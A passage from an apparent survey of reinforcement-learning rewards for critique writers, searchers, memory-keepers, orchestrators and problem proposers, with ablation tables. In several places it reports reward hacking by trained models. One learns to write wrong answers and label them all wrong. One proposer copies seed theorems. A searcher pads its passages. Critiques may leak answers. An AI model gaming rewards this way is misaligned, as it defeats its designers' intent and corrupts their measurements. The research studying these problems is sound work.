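The version in the last row has the same expected gradient as the full method, so comparing the two is a check on noise. Its accuracy on AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, is 2.8 points lower. The other gaps in AQuA accuracy are about as large, so they are weak evidence for any of the ingredients. On MATH the same comparison gives a gap of only 0.4 points, so the 2.7-point loss from dropping Stage II is fairly convincing, and the 1.0-point loss from dropping Stage I is less so. The clearest result is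 that, without the two protective terms, Stage II lowered verdict scores below their level at the end of Stage I, by 1.0 point on MATH and 6.6 points on AQuA.

Xi and colleagues also tested the critique writers with a checker that identified the wrong answers, so the writers didn't have to judge correctness themselves. Their method still did better than the others, which suggests that its advice had improved too.

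### How much does the revision reward add?

Tang and colleagues provide the cleanest measurement with RefCritic, which also combines the two rewards. A critique receives one point if its verdict on the solution is correct. If the solution was wrong and the verdict is correct, the critique also receives the fraction of eight revisions that are right. A critique with a mistaken verdict therefore receives nothing, even if the solver then succeeds. Because sampling revisions takes a lot of compute, the first 600 training steps used only the verdict reward and the next 300 used both.

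On AIME 2025, accuracy after revision rose by 6.8 points for a solver based on Qwen2.5-14B (from 14.4% to 21.2%) and by 7.2 points for one based on a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Tang and colleagues also ran a control for the Qwen2.5-14B solver that kept only the verdict reward for the last 300 steps. Accuracy in the control reached 19.6%, so the revision reward accounts for only 1.6 of the 6.8 points. It accounts for similarly small shares of the gains on AIME 2024 (1.3 of 9.3 points) and OlympiadBench (2.1 of 9.9).

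A critique writer can raise the score in this evaluation just by judging answers more accurately, because the solver revises only the answers that the critique writer calls wrong. If the critique writer calls a right answer right, the solver keeps it, whatever else the critique says. The stronger model had no such control. Over the last 300 steps, its score rose 1.2 points on AIME 2025, fell 0.7 on AIME 2024 and barely changed on OlympiadBench.

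RefCritic also got better at locating errors, although its training labels covered only whole solutions. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the step where a solution goes wrong, the two critique writers had average F1 scores of 68.0 and 77.1, compared with 49.7 and 68.8 for their base models given only a prompt. Training combined both rewards, so these scores don't show which one led to the improvement.

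### Newer experiments

Work from 2026 mostly supports combining a reward for correct verdicts with one for correct revisions, though papers differ on which reward needs correcting. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, started from the opposite problem to Xi and colleagues. Their critique writer was rewarded only for its verdict, and on balanced data a guess is right half the time, so many critiques with faulty reasoning earned full reward. Adding a reward for the correctness of one revision improved both critiques and solutions on Math-500. The model could also exploit the verdict reward when it wrote both the answers and the critiques but only its critiques counted towards training. It learned to write wrong answers and then label every answer wrong.

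Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, applied the staged approach to building interactive web pages. One model drafts a page, critiques the code without running it, and revises. For the first 15 updates, the critique's reward depends only on its verdicts about which requirements the page meets. After that, the reward also includes the average improvement over several revisions. The verdict reward adds the accuracy on met requirements to the accuracy on unmet ones and subtracts 1, so approving everything or rejecting everything scores zero on a page with both met and unmet requirements. This removes the incentive for the one-sided judging that appeared in Xi and colleagues' pilot. In ablations, the critique role benefited from both signals and from introducing them in stages. *ProCrit* (2026), which detects sarcasm in posts that combine images and text,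 instead rewards both calibrated scores and useful feedback from the start of reinforcement learning, and treats feedback that brings no visible improvement as neutral.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. A better revision doesn't establish that the critique caused it, because a capable solver may improve its text while ignoring the feedback. They varied one model at a time on a writing benchmark. A judge rated larger critique writers' critiques more highly, but the same solver gained little from them on average. Given identical critiques, larger solvers followed them more closely and improved more.

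The critique writer's reward comes from a judge that reads the original, the critique and the revision. The judge checks whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the solver acted on it and whether that aspect improved. An 8-billion-parameter critique writer trained this way beat versions trained only on revision quality or only on critique quality. Language models supplied both the rewards and the benchmark scores, so this is weaker evidence than a result checked against an answer key. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) similarly keeps a critique for training only if the revision is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant.

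The group baseline already removes part of this problem, because if the solver would have corrected a mistake anyway, no critique gains much of an advantage. Luck in individual revisions remains a problem, as do critiques that help for the wrong reason. *ReCrit* (2026) makes the related complaint that scoring only the second answer can't distinguish a repair from an answer that was right all along. The distinction matters more there because the model being trained writes both answers, so the first one can also change during training.

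### Does the critique writer teach or supply the answer?

A reward for better revisions can favour critiques that hand over the answer. Giving the critiques to a different solver partly tests whether trained writers do this. GPT-4o solved 20.6% of CodeContests problems alone, 21.0% with its own critiques and 23.0% with critiques from CTRL, the writer trained by Xie and colleagues. The model behind CTRL could solve only 7.9% by itself, so it would seldom have had a correct program to hand over. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o did better with critiques from the untrained model (35.4%) than from the trained one (33.4%). With the solver used in training, the trained model's critiques worked better.

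Xi and colleagues found smaller effects. Critiques from their 7-billion-parameter writer raised a 72-billion-parameter solver's accuracy on MATH-500 from 79.1% to 80.3%. With a reasoning model as the solver, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems, rose from 21.6% to 30.4%, but a critique writer with no reinforcement learning had already raised it to 29.8%. RCO's critiques also helped a 70-billion-parameter solver that was not used in training. With the control version's critiques, that solver did worse than when it revised without any critique.

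A critique that also helps solvers the writer wasn't trained with may still work by giving away the answer, since a correct answer is useful to almost any solver that reads it. Wholesale copying is a less likely explanation for better revisions when the solver is much stronger than the critique writer, because the writer's own answers would often be worse than the ones they replaced.

Reading the critiques is a more direct test. Xi and colleagues gave GPT-4o 600 critiques along with reference solutions. It found the verdict correct in 96.2% of them and rated 93.3% as high-quality. The sample included only critiques that had led to successful repairs, and the check didn't measure how many gave away the answer. Tang and colleagues did screen their fine-tuning data for leaked solutions, but the reward in their later reinforcement learning has no term that discourages leaks.

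Audits of other feedback systems give some idea of the risk that critiques will give away the answer. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) searched for the final answer in hints from models instructed not to reveal it. The highest rate was about 8% for a smaller Llama model and 2% for the 70-billion-parameter one, but this search misses hints that give away the method. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) used a judge model instead and found that teacher models leaked less when they had no access to the answer or solution. Critique writers in CTRL and Critique-RL don't see the answer key either, but they can work out an answer themselves. Rewarding them for better revisions encourages them to include it, an incentive that prompted tutors don't have.

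*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) builds a safeguard into the reward for a tutor trained by reinforcement learning. A judge model votes three times on each dialogue, and the majority can reject it. Grounds for rejection include stating the final answer before the student does, naming the key method before the student attempts the problem, and laying out the whole solution path so that only arithmetic remains. These rules also apply to hints phrased as questions, so asking what happens when the student factors out $x$ counts as telling the student to factor.

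## How are searchers and orchestrators trained by other models' results?

A critique writer can slip the answer into its message, but a searcher passes on documents that other people wrote, so it helps the answering model mainly by finding and choosing better ones. Searching for the user's exact question also provides an obvious baseline for comparison. An orchestrator, which splits up a task and delegates the parts, is harder to reward because its decisions affect the result only through long runs by other models.

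### Rewarding a searcher for beating plain retrieval

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search engine finds documents related to a question, and a language model called the generator reads them and answers. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, trained a 7-billion-parameter searcher to supply better documents to a frozen 14-billion-parameter generator. The process has four steps:

1. The system searches for the original question, and the searcher picks out the useful results.
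2. The searcher writes a new query and selects up to three of the documents that come back.
3. The searcher decides whether to stop or to repeat step 2, up to a fixed number of rounds.
4. The generator receives the question and all the selected documents, and writes an answer.

The reward, called Gain Beyond RAG, is

$$\mathrm{GBR}(Q) = \mathrm{Acc}\big(G(Q, D_{\text{s3}}), A\big) - \mathrm{Acc}\big(G(Q, D_{\text{RAG}}), A\big)$$

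Here $G(Q, D)$ is the generator's answer to question $Q$ given documents $D$, and $\mathrm{Acc}$ is 1 if that answer matches the correct answer $A$ and 0 otherwise. $D_{\text{s3}}$ contains the searcher's documents, and $D_{\text{RAG}}$ contains the top results for the original question.

This is a gain reward, so subtracting the second term doesn't change the expected gradient for any question. Jiang and colleagues compute that term in advance and train only on questions where it is zero, so the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

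Filtering the questions changes the training and cut the pool from 169,615 to 70,286. Many of the discarded questions would have taught the searcher little, since the generator could already answer them from the first results or from its own knowledge. But they are also the only questions on which extra searching can do harm. On the full set, the searcher would receive −1 for replacing good documents with worse ones, but after filtering that penalty never occurs. Xi and colleagues' 1.0 / 0.2 reward for critiques, which gave less weight to correct originals, had a milder version of this bias. Starting with the original question gives s3 some protection, because the first results are always available to select, and accuracy fell when the researchers removed that step. The test sets also included easy questions, so any harm done would show in the results.

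The table shows average accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks. Search-R1, the main baseline, is an earlier system that trains one model both to search and to answer. For this comparison, the frozen generators read the documents that Search-R1 had found.

| Generator at test time | Plain retrieval | Search-R1's documents | s3's documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.5 | 54.0 | 56.1 |
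| Qwen2.5-14B (used in training) | 50.6 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 51.1 | 57.8 | 58.9 |

The gain over plain retrieval was 7.0 to 7.8 points across the three generators and was smallest for the one used in training. The searcher evidently learned to find documents that are useful to generators in general. It also did well on medical questions, which its training set did not target. With Claude 3 Haiku and a collection that included medical texts, average accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 74.6% for plain retrieval and 71.8% for Search-R1's documents. On MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts, Search-R1 scored about 3 to 4 points higher with each generator.

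Training took 20 updates of 120 questions each, or about 2,400 examples, compared with 170,000 for Search-R1. Each update took about three times as long as one of Search-R1's because the generator had to answer every question, but the whole run took 114 minutes on the same hardware, compared with 3,780. The 2,400 examples don't include questions that were filtered out. About 41% passed the filter, so collecting 2,400 would mean testing about 5,800.

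The checker made a larger difference than the choice of rival. Jiang and colleagues accept an answer if it contains the correct phrase or a language model judges that it does. When they used exact match as the reward instead, average accuracy with Claude 3 Haiku fell from 58.9% to 50.5%, slightly below plain retrieval. Exact match rejects a full sentence naming Barack Obama when the answer key contains only his name. A searcher can't change how a frozen generator phrases its answers, so good documents often go unrewarded, whereas a model that writes its own answers can learn to be brief. Search-R1 trained on exact match, so its deficit of 1 to 2 points doesn't isolate the benefit of training the searcher separately.

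### Which generator should supply the reward?

*QAgent* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares two generators as sources of reward. Its searcher is a 3-billion-parameter model that plans, sends up to three queries at a time, and reflects on the results before searching again. In the first stage of training, the searcher also answers the question and is rewarded based on its answer. A case study of Search-R1 had suggested a problem with this kind of reward. Late in training, the model raised its reward by using documents better rather than by finding better ones, which doesn't help if another model will write the answer.

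In the second stage, a frozen generator answers from the retrieved documents. The searcher earns 1 point if that answer contains the correct one, and another 0.5 if the correct answer appears anywhere in the searcher's own run. The researchers tried this stage with a 3-billion-parameter generator and with a 7-billion-parameter one, and tested both searchers with both generators. The scores are the average percentage of answers that contained the correct one, over five benchmarks:

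| Source of the second-stage reward | Tested with 3B generator | Tested with 7B generator |
|---|---|---|
| None (first stage only) | 26.63 | 29.82 |
| 3B generator | 29.23 | 31.94 |
| 7B generator | 27.12 | 30.24 |

The larger generator (7B) gave higher and steadier rewards during training, but the searcher trained on the smaller generator's results did better on every benchmark, whichever generator answered at test time. If searchers mainly adapted to the generator they trained with, the searcher trained with the 7B generator should have done best when paired with it.

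Jiang, Shen and colleagues suggest that a small generator's success is better evidence that the documents were sufficient, because a large one can fill gaps from its own knowledge. Suppose one set of documents contains the answer and another doesn't. A well-informed generator might succeed 90% of the time with the first set and 70% with the second, while a less informed one succeeds 70% and 10% of the time. The average reward is twice as high with the well-informed generator (0.8 against 0.4), but the variance due to the documents (the signal) is only a ninth as large (0.01 against 0.09). A generator that ignored the documents or was too weak to use them would provide no signal, and *s3* lists dependence on a capable generator among its limitations.

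The evidence for preferring a smaller generator is weak. The gaps are about 2 points, and two of the five benchmarks had only 500 questions each, so each score on those two has a standard error of about 2 points. All the comparisons also involve the same two searchers, so an unlucky training run could account for the whole pattern. The extra training may also explain some of the gains from the second stage as a whole. Still, together with s3's similar gains across generators, the results give little reason to take the reward from the same model that will eventually read the documents. Critiques may be different, as GPT-4o's LiveCodeBench results with Xie and colleagues' critiques suggested.

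### Storing facts for later questions

A memory-keeper decides what to store from a long conversation so that another model can answer questions about it later. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a memory-keeper that receives a new piece of information along with related entries from memory, then adds, updates or deletes an entry, or does nothing. In the paper's example, a user mentions adopting a dog called Buddy and later mentions adopting another called Scout. An untrained memory-keeper treats the second remark as a contradiction and replaces Buddy with Scout. The trained one updates the entry to include both dogs, so the answering model can correctly answer that the user has two.

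The program applies the memory-keeper's chosen operation to the memory, and a frozen answering model uses the result to answer a question. The memory-keeper earns 1 if the answer exactly matches the key, so nobody has to label the right operation. The researchers used only 152 training questions, all from LoCoMo, a benchmark of conversations about 600 turns long. They then also trained the answering model to pick out the relevant entries from 60 candidates.

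The table compares the full system with Mem0, an existing memory system, and with a version that imitates examples generated by GPT-5. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer, and the judge score is a language model's rating of the answers.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: F1 | Llama-3.1-8B: judge | Qwen2.5-7B: F1 | Qwen2.5-7B: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 30.4 | 45.7 | 30.6 | 53.3 |
| Imitation of GPT-5 | 42.8 | 58.8 | 39.5 | 61.1 |
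| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 41.1 | 57.5 | 41.7 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 45.0 | 62.7 | 43.1 | 61.5 |

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older method that uses a value function, did slightly worse than imitation on the Llama model. GRPO beat imitation by 2.2 points of F1 on Llama and 3.6 on Qwen, but imitation beat Mem0 by much more, 12.4 and 8.9 points. Since both components were trained, the memory-keeper's reward accounts for only part of GRPO's gain over imitation.

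Yan and colleagues made credit assignment easier by training on conversation turns relevant to a later question. *Mem-T* (2026) points out that in ordinary use, a memory-keeper makes hundreds of decisions before any question arrives, and most are irrelevant to most questions. *Learning to Remember* (2026) gives each memory session the average score on all later questions, plus a bonus for valid tool calls. If a run ends with ten questions and one stored fact determines whether one of them is answered correctly, storing it raises the reward of every session by 0.1, including those that stored nothing useful. *Mem-T* instead assigns an answer's advantage to the operations that processed the relevant parts of the conversation and to the entries used to find the answer.

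A correct answer is weak evidence of a good memory. *InfoMem* (2026) argues that a right-or-wrong reward treats all successful runs alike, even if some produced better memories than others. *AWM* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions about long documents, adds a second test in which a frozen model answers from the memory alone. A run earns a positive reward only if both answers are right. If the agent is right but the frozen model is wrong, the reward is zero. If the agent is wrong, the run earns a penalty, which is smaller if the frozen model is right.

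*All-in-One Memory* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and replaces the final-answer reward with a separate reward model that scores each decision to search, store, skip or stop. Its system reached an F1 of 61.0 on LoCoMo, against 58.7 for *Mem-T*, but the two also organise their memories differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The reward model has to learn from labels showing which passages contain the evidence, whereas a reward based on answers needs only the answer key.

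### Kimi K2.5's orchestrator

Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes what Zhang, in the survey of agent teams, calls the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. The orchestrator can use tools itself or create sub-agents, give each a subtask and combine their results. The sub-agents are frozen earlier versions of the model, and only the orchestrator is trained. The Kimi Team chose this design partly because the final answer is a poor guide to how well each sub-agent did. Training starts with small sub-agents to save compute and later switches to larger ones, so the value of delegating a particular subtask can change during training.

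The reward for a run has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, and the second rewards it for subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the final result. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ fall to zero over the course of training.

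The first term is meant to prevent what the report calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator learns to do everything itself. Suppose it solves a task 60% of the time alone but only 50% of the time when it delegates, because it isn't yet good at dividing up the work. Rewarding only the final result would favour working alone, so the orchestrator would get little practice at delegating. A bonus of 0.2 for delegating raises the average reward for delegating to 0.7, above the 0.6 for working alone. If practice then raises the success rate of delegation to 70%, the orchestrator will keep delegating after the bonus is removed. If practice doesn't help, it can go back to working alone.

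The bonus can lead to spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator launches many sub-agents to collect the bonus without dividing the task usefully. Jiang, Shen and colleagues had a similar problem when trying to make their searcher's passages more varied. Every version they tried led to severe reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the intended job, and they suspect that the searcher was adding irrelevant passages. Kimi's reward for finished subtasks weakens the incentive to launch useless sub-agents, but an orchestrator could still collect it by assigning trivial subtasks. Unlike a baseline, both bonuses depend on what the orchestrator does, so they change the objective until they are faded out and only the final result is rewarded.

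Parallel work has to remain worthwhile once the bonuses are gone, and the way the system counts steps helps with this. An episode is a sequence of stages. In each stage $t$, the orchestrator takes $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ steps, usually one, and may launch a group of sub-agents, the $i$-th of which takes $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ steps. The number of critical steps is

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \Big)$$

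Only the slowest sub-agent in each group counts, because the others finish while it is still working. Take a search that one agent could complete in 20 steps. The orchestrator could instead use one step to launch sub-agents and one more to combine their results:

| Plan | Sub-agents' steps | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator works alone | None | 20 | 20 |
| Uneven division | 10, 6, 4 | 22 | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 |
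| Even division | 7, 7, 6 | 22 | 1 + 7 + 1 = 9 |
| Uneven division with five needless sub-agents | 10, 6, 4, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 32 | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 |

With a limit of 15 critical steps, the orchestrator would run out of steps working alone but could finish by delegating, so delegation raises its score for the final result without any bonus. The Kimi Team strengthened this incentive with training tasks that are difficult to complete one step at a time within the limits, though the prompts never tell the orchestrator to work in parallel. As the last row shows, needless sub-agents leave the number of critical steps unchanged unless they take longer than the slowest useful one, so the measure doesn't discourage wasted compute.

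The agent swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research, compared with 60.6% for the same model working alone. Much of that gap seems to come from the limit on how much text a single agent can process at once. When the single agent could discard its accumulated history, it scored 74.9%, 3.5 points below the swarm. On WideSearch, which tests broad information gathering, the swarm scored 79.0% against 72.7% and reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times faster. These comparisons don't separate the benefit of having sub-agents from the benefit of training the orchestrator, which would require testing an untrained orchestrator with the same sub-agents.

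Freezing the sub-agents doesn't solve the problem of assigning credit over time, since a good delegation and a wasteful one in the same run still get equal credit. None of the works Zhang collected up to May 2026 explicitly used reinforcement learning to train the decision of when a team should stop. s3's searcher learns when to stop, but only for its own search. Moonshot's help page, Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, lists the same training method as for K2.5, with the limit on sub-agents raised from 100 to 300.

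### Rewarding the plan instead of its result

Kimi's structural bonuses are temporary aids, whereas *DecomposeR* (Hussain, Wu and Lu, 2026) rewards the planner only for structure. The system writes long research reports. The planner draws up a graph in which search nodes feed into nodes that each summarise a branch of the research, which feed into a final answer node. After seeing the search results, the planner revises the graph once, and an answerer then carries out the plan. The two roles share an 8-billion-parameter model but have separate sets of trainable weights.

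The planner's reward never depends on the answerer's output, so in the terms used here it is a direct reward. A plan that breaks the format rules scores zero. Otherwise the reward is

$$R_{\text{plan}} = 0.4\, C_{\text{rub}} + 0.3\, Q_{\text{search}} + 0.3\, E_{\text{graph}}$$

For each training question, a language model has listed points that a good report should cover, and $C_{\text{rub}}$ measures how closely the plan's text matches them in meaning. $Q_{\text{search}}$ rewards search queries that are relevant and different from one another. $E_{\text{graph}}$ rewards plans that have several distinct branches, use the same evidence in more than one branch and combine different inputs. Its terms for the number of searches and branches use $1 - 1/k$, so going from one search to two adds 0.5, while going from nine to ten adds only about 0.01. This limits the benefit of padding a plan, a problem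 that also arises in Kimi as spurious parallelism.

The answerer trains afterwards, with the planner fixed. To check that the plans themselves had improved, Hussain and colleagues gave plans from four planners to GPT-4.1, which wrote all the reports:

| Planner | DeepResearchBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on examples only | 35.4 | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Then trained jointly on the final report's score | 37.5 | 37.3 | 65.5 |
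| Then trained on the structural reward | 39.8 | 39.7 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5 with a prompt | 39.5 | 40.3 | 68.5 |

The structural reward improved the planner at least about twice as much as joint training did, and brought it level with GPT-5. This is good evidence that the reward captures something useful, because GPT-4.1 played no part in the training. But it doesn't show that a structural reward is better than Kimi's approach. In the joint version, the planner and answerer changed together and received the same final score, so the two versions differ in both reward and training schedule. Rewarding a planner for a frozen answerer's results would separate the two effects.

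The structural reward takes less compute because scoring a plan doesn't require generating a full report. But someone has to decide in advance what makes a plan good. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that matching by meaning can give too much credit to text that is similar to a required point but incomplete. Leaving out part of the reward can also hurt performance. When they removed $E_{\text{graph}}$ and retrained, the full system scored 34.1 on DeepResearchBench and 35.8 on HealthBench, below the 36.3 and 39.1 it had reached before any reinforcement learning.

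## How is a question-setter rewarded through its solver?

A searcher or an orchestrator does its job well if the models downstream of it succeed. A question-setter, or proposer, needs a different kind of reward because it writes practice problems for a solver to train on. Rewarding it for each of the solver's right answers would teach it to write trivial problems such as 2 + 2, while rewarding it for each wrong answer would teach it to write impossible or garbled ones.

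Practice problems are meant to help the solver do better on other problems later, so a high score on them is not a goal in itself.

### Rewarding intermediate difficulty

The usual answer is a reward that peaks when the solver succeeds some of the time. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SPELL*, trained one model to play three roles. A questioner reads some documents and writes a question with a reference answer, a responder attempts the question eight times, and a verifier judges whether each attempt matches the reference. If $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the questioner's reward follows a Gaussian curve:

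$$r(s) = \exp\left(-\frac{(s - 0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \frac{0.5}{3}$$

In *SPELL*, the question-setter's reward is 1 when the responder's solve rate is 0.5, and it falls to 0.32 at a solve rate of 0.25. The reward curve would give 0.01 at solve rates of 0 and 1, but *SPELL* sets the reward to zero there. A question that the responder can answer without the documents gets −0.5, and a badly formatted one gets −1.

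This shape suits GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of answers that all have the same score. With eight attempts at a problem, the chance of a mixed group, containing both right and wrong answers, is 99% if the solver's success probability is 0.5, 90% if it is 0.25, and 34% if it is 0.05. The Gaussian is centred at 0.5 because a right-or-wrong score varies most there. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives every mixed group the same average squared advantage, so avoiding the extremes probably matters more than hitting 0.5 exactly.

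The first widely used designs of this kind appeared earlier in 2025. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model to propose and solve programming tasks, such as predicting a program's output. Running the program supplies the right answer. The proposer's reward is $1 - s$, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds, so the highest reward goes to a task solved only once. A proposer can't reliably collect that reward, though, because a very hard task often produces no successes at all. If the true success probability is $p$ and the solver makes $n$ attempts, the expected reward is

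$$(1 - p) - (1 - p)^n$$

With eight attempts this peaks at $p \approx 0.26$, so the design favours harder problems than the Gaussian does.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics problems with no answer key. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer is treated as correct, which can make training collapse if that answer is often wrong. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the question-setter's reward is $1 - 2|\hat p - 0.5|$, minus a penalty for resembling other questions in the batch. Without the penalty, average accuracy in mathematics fell from 49.1% to 45.8%, so rewarding difficulty alone was not enough to produce a good set of questions. *MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the same function, scaled by half, for questions about computer-drawn images. Its proposer also writes an easy question about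 each image to check that the drawing matches its description, and credit for that question is capped so that the proposer can't rely on easy questions for its reward.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, added a judge so that the method would work on questions no program can check. One model plays proposer, solver and judge. The proposer's reward is the average of the judge's rating of the question, a difficulty score and a format score. The difficulty score is 1 minus the judge's average rating of the solver's answers, so it doesn't drop to zero for impossible questions.

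| Solve rate | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SPELL* | 0 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 | 0 |
| *Absolute Zero* | 0 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *R-Zero* (agreement with the most common answer) | – | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| *Multi-Agent Evolve* (difficulty score only) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The judge's rating of the question is meant to make up for this, but only partly does. Suppose an unsolvable question gets a quality rating of 0.2 and its answers average 0.2, while a clear, easy question gets 0.9 for both. With full marks for format, each question earns the question-setter a reward of 0.67. A separate filter keeps the unsolvable question out of the solver's training pool because its quality rating is below 0.7. Removing the filter lowered average accuracy from 59.9% to 56.2%, close to the untrained model's 55.3%.

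### How much does training the proposer add?

A solver can also improve by practising on problems from a proposer that gets no reward. In *Absolute Zero*, training a 7-billion-parameter model in both roles raised its average score by about 7 points, and training it only as a solver raised the score by 1.4 points less. In *Multi-Agent Evolve*, removing the proposer's training reduced the gain from 4.5 points to 2.5. The two roles share weights in both systems, so an unrewarded proposer still changes as the solver learns.

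Huang and colleagues kept the roles in separate models, which makes the comparison cleaner. Across four base models, the full method raised average mathematics accuracy by 2.1 to 7.4 points. Training the proposer accounted for 1.5 to 4.9 of those points.

### Rewarding the direction of learning

Equally hard problems can differ greatly in what a solver learns from them. A solver might fail half the time at both adding long columns of digits and writing proofs by induction, but practice at only one of these may help with the problems its designers care about. When the reward is based on agreement among the solver's answers, the question-setter gets the maximum reward for an ambiguous question that splits those answers evenly between two readings, although the solver has nothing to learn from it.

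Several projects from 2026 therefore supplement or replace the solve rate. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for disagreement among several versions of the solver. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) rewards optimisation problems whose structure is informative at the solver's current level, and reports better results than with a solve-rate reward.

*CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a problem for moving the solver's weights in a useful direction. The method needs a set of reference problems that represent the skills the designer wants. Let $L_{\text{ref}}$ be the solver's loss on their solutions, which is high when the solver finds those solutions improbable. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on a verified solution to the proposed problem. A small training step of size $\eta$ on that solution moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g$, which lowers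 the reference loss by

$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - L_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx \eta\, \langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle$$

where $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the gradient of the reference loss. The inner product $\langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle$ is positive if practising the new problem would also help with the reference problems, and negative if it would hurt.

The inner product also grows with the length of $g$, so the reward uses the cosine of the angle between the two gradients instead:

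$$r = \frac{\langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle}{\|g\|\, \|g_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

If a solver has two weights and the reference gradient is (1, 0), a problem with gradient (3, 4) has an inner product of 3 with the reference but a cosine of 0.6, because most of its effect is on the second weight. A problem with gradient (1, 0) has a smaller inner product of 1 but a higher cosine, also 1. In single runs, using the cosine instead of the inner product gave scores 2.3 points higher on coding and 3.0 points higher on mathematics.

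Difficulty still matters, because a problem can earn this reward only if the solver gets it right in some attempts but not all. Another approximation is that the calculation treats the solver as if it learned by imitating a solution, when it actually learns by reinforcement. Using reinforcement-learning gradients for both sides of the comparison took 1.7 times the compute and gave lower accuracy.

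For coding, the reference was 32 problems from the MATH training set with their solutions. The proposer never saw them, and the solver trained only on the proposer's programming tasks. The rest of the set-up followed *Absolute Zero*, with a 7-billion-parameter model in both roles. The table gives average accuracy late in training on three coding and five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
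|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver role only | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Both roles, difficulty reward | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Both roles, cosine reward | 58.4 | 50.4 |

The difficulty reward did not improve mathematics scores compared with leaving the proposer untrained, though the solver-only version was run only once, while the two versions with a trained proposer were run three times each. The cosine reward's lead of 1.5 points in coding is large compared with the variation between runs, but its lead of 2.7 points in mathematics is only about one and a half times its standard error. *CompassPlay* describes mathematics as outside the training domain. This is true of the solver's tasks, but the cosine reward, unlike the difficulty reward, explicitly favours problems that help with MATH solutions.

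Calculating the gradients also takes compute. A full run with the cosine reward used 95 GPU-hours (hours of training multiplied by the number of processors), compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. At 69 GPU-hours, the cosine reward led by only 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics, and at 40 GPU-hours it was behind in both.

The second experiment was in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a program can check. The proposer saw a seed, a theorem the solver had already proved, and wrote a related one. There was no outside reference set, so the gradient of the seed's proof served as the reference. The proposer could easily earn the reward by copying the seed, because a copy has almost the same gradient. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies. In an earlier audit, 77.5% were the seed with only names and spacing changed.

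The remedy was to multiply the cosine by $1 - J$, where $J$ is the overlap in wording between the new theorem and its seed. A copy with a cosine of 1 and an overlap of 0.9 then earns 0.1, less than the 0.18 for a fresh theorem with a cosine of 0.3 and an overlap of 0.4. Copying fell below 0.5%. The solver improved most with both factors. Compared with the difficulty reward, it proved an average of 13.6 more target theorems with the combined reward, 3.1 more with the cosine alone and 7.9 fewer with $1 - J$ alone.

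The combined reward reached the difficulty reward's final total in 40% fewer GPU-hours, but progress was slow by then, so the gap in totals was small. After 150 iterations, the combined reward had reached 2,031 of 3,323 theorems and the difficulty reward 2,010. Each method was run only once.

### Credit for later learning

A difficulty reward credits the proposer for how the solver currently performs on a problem. The alternative is to credit the proposer for how much the solver improves on other problems after practising. *CompassPlay* estimates this improvement without having the solver practise. The earlier *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) measures improvement directly. Its teacher adjusts a student's training, for example by choosing its tasks, and earns a reward based on the student's relative improvement.

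Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, applied this to language models in a method called SOAR. Teacher and student start as copies of the same 3-billion-parameter model, and the goal is to solve mathematics problems that this model failed 128 times out of 128. Each step of the teacher's training runs as follows:

1. The teacher writes several sets of 64 problems with answers, without seeing the hard problems.
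2. A copy of the student trains on each set for ten updates.
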